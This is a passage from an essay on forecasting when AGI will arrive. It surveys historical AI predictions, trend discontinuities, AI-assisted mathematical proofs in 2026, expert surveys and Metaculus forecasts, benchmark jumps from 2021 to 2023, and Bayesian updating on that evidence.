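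Nuclear weapons are an imperfect comparison too. Most people first heard of them after the bombing of Hiroshima, but Aird attributes much of the surprise to wartime secrecy. In 2020, he thought AI research was far more open than nuclear research had been. AI research has since become less open. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he was virtually certain AI companies were holding back at least one major result in cryptography.

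None of this implies that AGI will come soon. Yudkowsky himself wrote that people can rarely predict the timing of such developments confidently more than a year or two ahead. His point counts equally against being sure that AGI will arrive by 2030 and being sure that it will take until 2060.

### When AI researchers were too optimistic

Early AI researchers often made the opposite mistake, expecting progress too soon. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the workshop among its five case studies. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon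 wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

These examples also have a selection problem, because people remember bold promises better than cautious guesses. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most appear to have expected human-level AI to take at least four more decades.

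*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint when it was a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). Legg's 2009 forecast, with its mode in 2025, falls in the same range.

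Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had named a date within five years of their expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala argued that we should expect experts to be bad at predicting AGI. Experts do best when they make similar judgements repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone predicting AGI may wait decades to find out, by which time the field has changed completely. They also found that the expert forecasts looked much like the 15 predictions that had already failed.

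The last comparison is weaker than it looks because most of the 95 predictions had not yet come due by 2012. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by then only if it had allowed less than 22 years, so the failed predictions necessarily had relatively short waits. The similarity between experts and non-experts also doesn't prove that both were wrong. The wide spread is better evidence of error, because when experts' dates differ by fifty years, most of them must be far from the true date.

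### How often technology jumps ahead of its trend

Forecasters can't rely on extrapolation alone, because technology sometimes improves in sudden jumps. Researchers at AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, examined 38 historical trends to see how often this happens. They extended each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then measured how many years of progress at the previous rate each new advance was worth. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. Another five were clearly worth between ten and a hundred years, and 48 more departed from less certain trends by at least ten years.

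Nuclear weapons were one of the ten. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, per unit of weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. At the earlier exponential rate, that increase would have taken more than five thousand years.

About a third of the trends contained at least one of these century-sized jumps, with an average chance of 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, any one trend has about a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade. The true rate for an ordinary technology is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. But a much smaller jump would matter for AGI. An advance worth ten years of progress could move a forecast from 2040 to 2030.

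Some jumps were foreseeable. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic went about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect Atlantic crossings until their range was long enough to cover the whole distance. Someone who followed trends in both speed and range could have expected a sudden change. A surprising invention may also take time to have practical effects, as this crossing came sixteen years after the Wright brothers' first flights.

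Many other trends were smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of trend stood out. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables also grew without clear jumps. Computer hardware is the best-known example. Armstrong and Sotala attribute Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to many engineers solving many separate problems, with their successes and failures averaging out into a predictable rate. They call this kind of progress "grind" and contrast it with "insight", which depends on new ideas and is much harder to predict. Researchers can therefore use a hardware trend to predict when AGI will arrive only if they have good reason to think that AGI needs no unpredictable insight.

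### Mathematics in late 2026

Armstrong and Sotala's examples of insight were the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the P versus NP problem. They thought the age of the Riemann hypothesis suggested that a proof was probably not close. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule similarly gives a chance of 14/167, or about 8%, that a conjecture unproved for 153 years would be proved in the next 14.

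A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came in November 2026. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure any more, since AI had already proved a weaker version. The next morning he learned that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had obtained a proof with Anthropic's models. One of Aaronson's readers had won a bet that someone would resolve the problem by the end of 2027. People can predict the timing of a proof without knowing how it will work, but this bet is weak evidence of foresight because a popular blog will usually have at least one reader who bet correctly.

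The computer scientist William Gasarch has predicted a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture both too early and too late. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), he recalls expecting in 2006 that someone would prove it by 2011. In 2016 he expected a proof by 2026, which was correct. But by January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI released a proof that October, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*.

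In another case, many experts were wrong about the answer itself. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how the work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how mathematicians lowered the best known exponent to 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. Many expected the true value to be 2, the lowest conceivable. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published a method that achieves 9/4, or 2.25, and then a proof that no method can do better. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the answer was 2, though he saw no strong argument for it.

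How large the new method's improvement looks also depends on the baseline. At the average pace since 1969, the exponent's fall from 2.371 to 2.25 would have taken about 15 years. But the exponent had already reached about 2.376 by 1990, and at the pace since then, the same fall would have taken many centuries.

P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts, including Aaronson and his fellow computer scientist Lance Fortnow, believe the answer is no (P ≠ NP). On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off. Eight days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow repeated his long-standing view that he would not live to see one, from a human or a machine.

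Aaronson was reacting to a rapid series of results. He had never expected ω > 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI had also just proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But VP ≠ VNP concerns only calculations built from addition and multiplication. Fortnow stresses that a proof of P ≠ NP must rule out every efficient algorithm, and he sees no good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to having cavemen work together to reach the moon.

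The disagreement is largely about how much harder the general problem is than its algebraic relatives, which nobody can measure yet. Fortnow's lack of a promising approach is only weak evidence of a long wait, because experts usually see no approach until shortly before a discovery. A commenter on his post added that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so ruling out a proof in one lifetime requires great confidence that centuries of human work wouldn't produce one. That is a good reason to doubt Fortnow's certainty, but it doesn't establish that Aaronson is right, since his feeling has no track record on this problem either.

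### What this means for a timeline distribution

The historical record supports widening AGI forecasts in both directions, but it does not favour any particular date. In the earlier lognormal example, raising σ from 1.08 to 1.4 leaves the median at 8 years, but the chance of AGI within two years and the chance that it takes more than 32 years each rise from 10% to 16%. The 80% interval then runs from 16 months to 48 years.

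History doesn't determine how large σ should be, so 1.4 is only an illustration. A forecaster who has already widened a model's output to allow for unknown errors, as Lifland did, may have accounted for much of this uncertainty and should not add it twice.

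## Surveys of AI researchers and pooled forecasts

Many people base their central estimate on what others expect. Since 2023, researchers and forecasting websites have published median dates for human-level AI that range from 2030 to 2116. Much of this range comes from differences in who answered and what they were asked, and some comes from how analysts turned the answers into a probability curve.

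### An early survey and its tail

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. They were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Later surveys used the same term with a stricter definition that covered every task, not just most professions.

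| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone (median) | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
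| Everyone (mean) | 170 of 549 | 2036 | 2081 | 2183 |

The overall median of 2040 largely reflects the replies from the two AGI conferences, which supplied 72 of the 170. The median in every other group was 2048 or 2050.

The means are much later than the medians because nobody could answer earlier than 2012, while the form accepted any year up to 5000. With 163 people naming a year for the 50% question, changing one answer from 2040 to 3000 would raise the mean by about six years and hardly affect the median. The 41-year gap between median and mean on this question therefore shows that a minority expected a very long wait. For the 90% question, the gap is 108 years.

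Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" answers from the averages, so even the means leave out the most sceptical respondents. Seven people answered "never" to the 50% question and 28 to the 90% question. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median for 90% moves from the 50th percentile of the dates people gave to about the 60th, which is probably later than 2075.

This tail comes from disagreement between people. The three medians give a rough idea of the tail in a typical respondent's own distribution. The medians for 10%, 50% and 90% probability fall about 9, 27 and 62 years after the start of 2013. The gap between 50% and 90% is almost twice as long as the gap between 10% and 50%, so the distribution is skewed to the right. It is less skewed than a lognormal fitted to the first two points, because that lognormal would take 81 years to reach 90%.

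Müller and Bostrom also published very different results from a 2006 conference that marked fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop. Of 123 people who voted on when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never".

### Turning three answers into a curve

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the two most recent in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 replied. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues, offered them $50 each and received 2,778 replies. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

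| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the wider sample does not explain the change.

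Each respondent supplied only three points on a cumulative curve. For HLMI, the median answers among people who had to name dates were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To get a probability for every year, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its density at a wait of t years is proportional to

t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

where the shape k and the scale θ are adjustable. A computer chooses the values that minimise the squared differences between the person's probabilities and the curve's. For the median answers, k = 1.5 and θ = 16.8 years work well, giving 10%, 50% and 89% at the three dates.

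A curve with two adjustable parameters can't always match three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which multiplies the odds several hundredfold. The fitting method allows this because it penalizes an error of five percentage points equally near 50% and near 99%. But when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, the pooled result barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

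How people's curves are combined matters far more. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose one person thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and another spreads the probability evenly over the next 200. The averaged curve reaches 50% after 18 years, when the first person is at 91% and the second at 9%, but it doesn't reach 90% until year 160. The first person's forecast largely determines the median, while the second's determines the tail. A mixture of hypotheses behaves the same way.

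The actual answers were even more divided. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so a pooled probability around the middle matches few respondents' views. The averaged curve for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski prefers to use the median probability for each year, which gives a narrower curve, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. He also merges the answers about tasks and occupations. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

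### How the wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents to name the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They asked the other half for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. If people had settled beliefs, both versions would give the same curve. But the median respondent who named years expected a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median probability given for 20 years was only 30% and did not reach 50% until 40 years. The pooled curves differ by the same factor of two, with medians of 17 and 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines them, so asking only one form of the question could have produced 2040 or 2057.

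The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is larger still. The medians, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, ought to be close together, because a machine that can beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by economic deployment, but this fits the questions poorly, since respondents were told in both to consider feasibility, not adoption. The order of the questions may have had some effect. Before they gave a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think harder about the most difficult cases. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap.

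The answers about when AI could do an AI researcher's job are also hard to reconcile with those about HLMI. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do the job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. The median answers for HLMI by the same years were higher, at 10% and 30%, even though HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does. Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves, but at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

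Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extended that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 years they gave for full automation. This is some reason to prefer the earlier date, although the method assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far.

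People who cite the survey also usually report only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski found seven articles from 2024 that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so changes in its results don't depend on who happened to reply. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting political and economic events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026.

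The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Because it must meet this standard in every such occupation, a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. A footnote in the same article instead describes the milestone as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is stricter about skill but looser about coverage.

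Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80%. Panellists then said when they expected this, assuming it happens before 2100. The median answers were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. The institute's heading for this result gives the 2050 median without mentioning this assumption, so readers could easily take 2050 for the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

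To remove the condition, multiply each conditional probability by 80%.

| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. The 90th percentile is after 2100, but the answers don't show how long after. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional median is later than 2047.

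This calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 60% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But the panellists' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 40% and 18%, with a median of 19%. The shortcut is exact if the people most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That pattern is plausible, so 2057 is probably not far off, but confirming this would require the individual answers.

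The question about agreement adds a further delay, because a majority of the panel may take years to accept that a new system meets the definition. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 and a long argument about it afterwards should give a date later than 2035.

Because LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, it can also track how participants' forecasts change. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one point, a much smaller change than the one between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys.

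### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time. Its main AGI question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), has attracted about 1,900 forecasters. According to 80,000 Hours, their median was about 50 years away in 2020. It has moved in both directions since the start of 2025:

| Date of reading | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
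|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | not available |
| February 2026 | 2033 | from 2029 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| November 2026 or later | April 2030 | not available |

The latest Metaculus median, 15 April 2030, is within two weeks of the early 2025 median. The date moved in between and then returned, while the time remaining until it fell from about five years to less than three and a half. The pooled forecast also has a long tail. In early 2025, a quarter of the probability fell after April 2038 and 1.7% after 2199.

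To meet the question's criteria, a single unified system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges can send text, images and audio and try hard to expose the machine. It must also meet conditions on expert knowledge, programming and robotic skill. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict in one respect, because robotics lags behind other abilities and an AI that could do most office work might fail. It also considers the definition too lenient, since no condition requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas, and an AI that could not do most remote jobs might pass. The question could also stay open after a capable system exists, because someone has to run the tests.

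Metaculus's second question, about "weakly general" AI, shows how much a few odd criteria can matter. Among other things, the system must solve the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from images and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median forecast had fallen from 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026. That month passed without a qualifying system, and in the second half of 2026 the median was September 2027, even though AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics. Precise criteria make a forecast easier to score, but the result can depend on whether anyone has trained a model for a narrow task, such as playing an old video game.

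### Who answers, and what they know

The response rate to the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 15%, so if half of the respondents hold some view, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. To check whether respondents differed from non-respondents, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the survey under-represents the people closest to the most advanced systems. Most of the characteristics they checked had no clear relationship with HLMI dates, but respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others. People in Asia were slightly less likely to reply, which may have made the pooled date a little later.

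Some people decline to answer surveys because they object to the questions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom later pressed 28 non-respondents for answers and got three. One gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI that was much later than their group's median, and the other two gave earlier dates. Three answers are too few to show a bias in either direction.

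The choice of whom to invite can distort a survey's sample more than refusals do. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a private summit on existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. This includes physical work, which LEAP leaves out, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates without it. LEAP's definition is harder to meet in other ways, since it covers every non-physical occupation and sets the bar at the 90th percentile. Still, the differences in definition seem unlikely to account for most of the 24 years between 2033 and 2057. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on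 its risks, and the organisers invited people who do that work.

Short timelines have also spread beyond AI specialists. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in September 2026, found that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. The survey is a better guide to opinion in government than to when AGI will arrive, because few respondents can have had independent evidence about the date.

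An AI researcher may be an expert on one class of algorithms but have no practice in forecasting the whole field. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% of respondents said that they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but tend to know less about AI, and they earned their reputations on events a few months or years away. Skilled forecasters also disagree with one another, as 80,000 Hours shows by comparing two groups that used the Metaculus definition of AGI. In 2022, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record and a strong interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but such a large difference suggests that interest in AI affects the answer at least as much as forecasting skill does.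 Superforecasters also underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, a question closer to their expertise than predicting a date. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Someone who holds this view can still expect the missing idea to arrive within five years, so the figure doesn't imply long timelines, though many people cite it as evidence for them. It matters most for a forecaster who uses a mixture like the earlier one, with 60% on present methods and 40% on an unknown discovery. Changing those weights to 24% and 76% to match the survey would move the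 median from 8 years to 27. That change would be too large, because the share of people who call something unlikely is not the probability that it won't happen, and the answers predate the results of 2026.

Adding forecasters helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, an average of n forecasts is about as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. An average of 1,900 forecasts is therefore worth about 10 independent forecasts if the correlation is 0.1, and about 2 if it is 0.5.

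Metaculus users can see the community's forecast, and they read many of the same arguments. In late 2026, the main factors listed beside the AGI question included a November post in which Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, argues for an early date. If forecasters moved their estimates because of that post, averaging the Metaculus median with Kokotajlo's own counts part of his opinion twice.

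## The capability jumps of 2021 to 2023 as evidence for short timelines

In 2022 and 2023, survey respondents, Metaculus forecasters and several well-known researchers moved their predicted dates for AGI much earlier. Many were reacting to the same events. In about two years, language models went from failing most school and professional exams to passing many of them. How much these results should have shortened anyone's timeline depends on how likely the results were if AGI was still decades away.

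### Before and after

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best language model tested solved 6.9%. The researchers also gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Making the models bigger barely helped. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to reach 40%, while GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². They concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

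Fifteen months later, a Google model called Minerva scored 50.3%. Other tests show similar changes.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6.9% (best model, March 2021) | 50.3% (Minerva, June 2022) |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | about 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | 86.4% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
| HumanEval (writing short Python functions) | 0% (GPT-3) and 28.8% (Codex), July 2021 | 67.0% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
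| Uniform Bar Exam (for American lawyers) | 213 out of 400 (GPT-3.5) | 298 out of 400 (GPT-4, March 2023) |

The MMLU baseline comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which found that the largest GPT-3 model beat random guessing by almost 20 percentage points. The HumanEval baseline comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code. The GPT-4 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

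Minerva's result came mainly from further training and voting rather than from size. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers raised this to 33.6%. Having the model solve each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers rarely agree. With the same training and voting, a version with 62 billion parameters reached 43.4%, using less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the parameters in the 2021 estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress needed new methods, but those methods arrived in little more than a year.

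Progress on the bar exam also surprised researchers. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part in December 2022. The model reached a passing rate in two subjects, well above what the researchers had expected after two decades of related work. They now thought it quite possible that a model would pass within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so in about three months.

OpenAI placed GPT-4's bar exam score in the top 10% of test takers, which was too high. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) could match that figure only by using results from the February exam, which is mostly taken by people who failed in July. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers overall and the 42nd on the essays. GPT-4's abilities were also uneven. It ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.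 On the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, it scored 30 out of 150, the average score for random guessing.

These tests are now mainly of historical interest. Barnett's (2021) forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. According to the summary of "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks", a May 2026 newsletter included in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, designers of new tests have to give up at least one of four familiar features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and problems that human experts still solve better than AI.

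### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group had helped create MATH and MMLU, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four tests as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result |
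|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | not given here | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | not given here | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters expected scores on MATH to rise by about 6 points, but they rose by 43. The central forecast for 2025 was 52%, so the models made almost four years of expected progress in one year. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If those intervals had been well calibrated and the four tests independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The tests were not independent, so the actual chance was higher.

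The contest had weaknesses, since the prize money averaged about $20 per person for each question and the website limited how wide a distribution could be. But better-paid forecasters with more freedom also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had separately hired Samotsvety to forecast MATH for 2026, and the 2022 result was around the 75th percentile of their 2026 distribution. Lifland, who took part in the contest, thought the result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even if the website had let him enter any distribution. Steinhardt had found the forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high.

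The size of the miss also depended on timing, because Google happened to publish Minerva's score on the day the question closed. Until then the published record was 6.9%, so a forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic if the contest had ended one day earlier. When progress comes in jumps, a forecaster can be roughly right about the pace over several years and badly wrong about a particular date. Progress on the fourth test, which measures robustness, was slower than forecast, a result that people usually leave out when they cite the contest as evidence for short timelines.

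Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for the following summer. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that GPT-4's MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. Metaculus's forecasts were slightly better than his, but the Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second time. Although GPT-4 astonished the public, its test scores were well within the range that the better forecasters had expected eight months earlier.

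### Who changed their minds, and why

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away and no longer believed this. He now estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He suspected that GPT-4's learning algorithm was better than the brain's because the model held far more knowledge than any one person in far fewer connections than a human brain has. He also stressed that identical copies of a model can share what each learns. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, told a US Senate committee that July that human-level AI, which people had thought decades or even centuries away, could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years.

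In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who had published an influential model of AI timelines two years earlier, raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put it at 50% by 2040. She listed seven main reasons for the change, roughly in order of importance, and faster progress on benchmarks than forecasters had expected came sixth. The first was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI to a system that could automate most machine-learning research, because she thought this would speed up further progress many times over. The second was that such a system might not need to learn long, unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Another was a correction to her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The capability jumps therefore accounted for only a small part of her revision, most of which came from rethinking the problem.

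Kokotajlo's forecasts were even less connected with the jumps. The AI Futures Project infers from his Metaculus forecasts that his median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020, a few months after the release of GPT-3, it was 2030. It then moved only to 2029 in 2021 and 2027 in December 2022, and he later wrote that events had "gone mostly as I expected". The last move came in the year he joined OpenAI, so it may partly reflect what he saw there.

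Lifland's revision is the clearest case of someone changing a forecast because of test scores. His median was 2060 in 2021. In July 2022 he moved it to about 2050, writing that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. By January 2024 it was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but he thinks GPT-4 was probably one of the reasons.

### How a jump should change a forecast

Impressive progress favours short timelines only if it was more likely under short timelines than under long ones. Suppose that in 2021 a forecaster gave a 20% chance to AGI by 2035 ("short") and an 80% chance to AGI later or never ("long"). The forecaster thought that a capability jump as large as the one that followed had a 60% chance under "short" and a 15% chance under "long".

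Before the jump, the forecaster gives a 12% chance (0.20 × 0.60) to short timelines with a jump, and also a 12% chance (0.80 × 0.15) to long timelines with a jump. Once the jump has happened, only these two possibilities remain, and they are equally likely, so the probability of short timelines rises from 20% to 50%.

The same calculation is simpler with odds. The forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 4 on "short". The likelihood ratio is 60/15 = 4, and multiplying the odds by 4 makes them even. Different likelihoods give very different answers:

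| Chance of the jump under "short" | Chance under "long" | Likelihood ratio | New probability of "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| 90% | 15% | 6 | 60% |
| 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| 60% | 45% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 20% |

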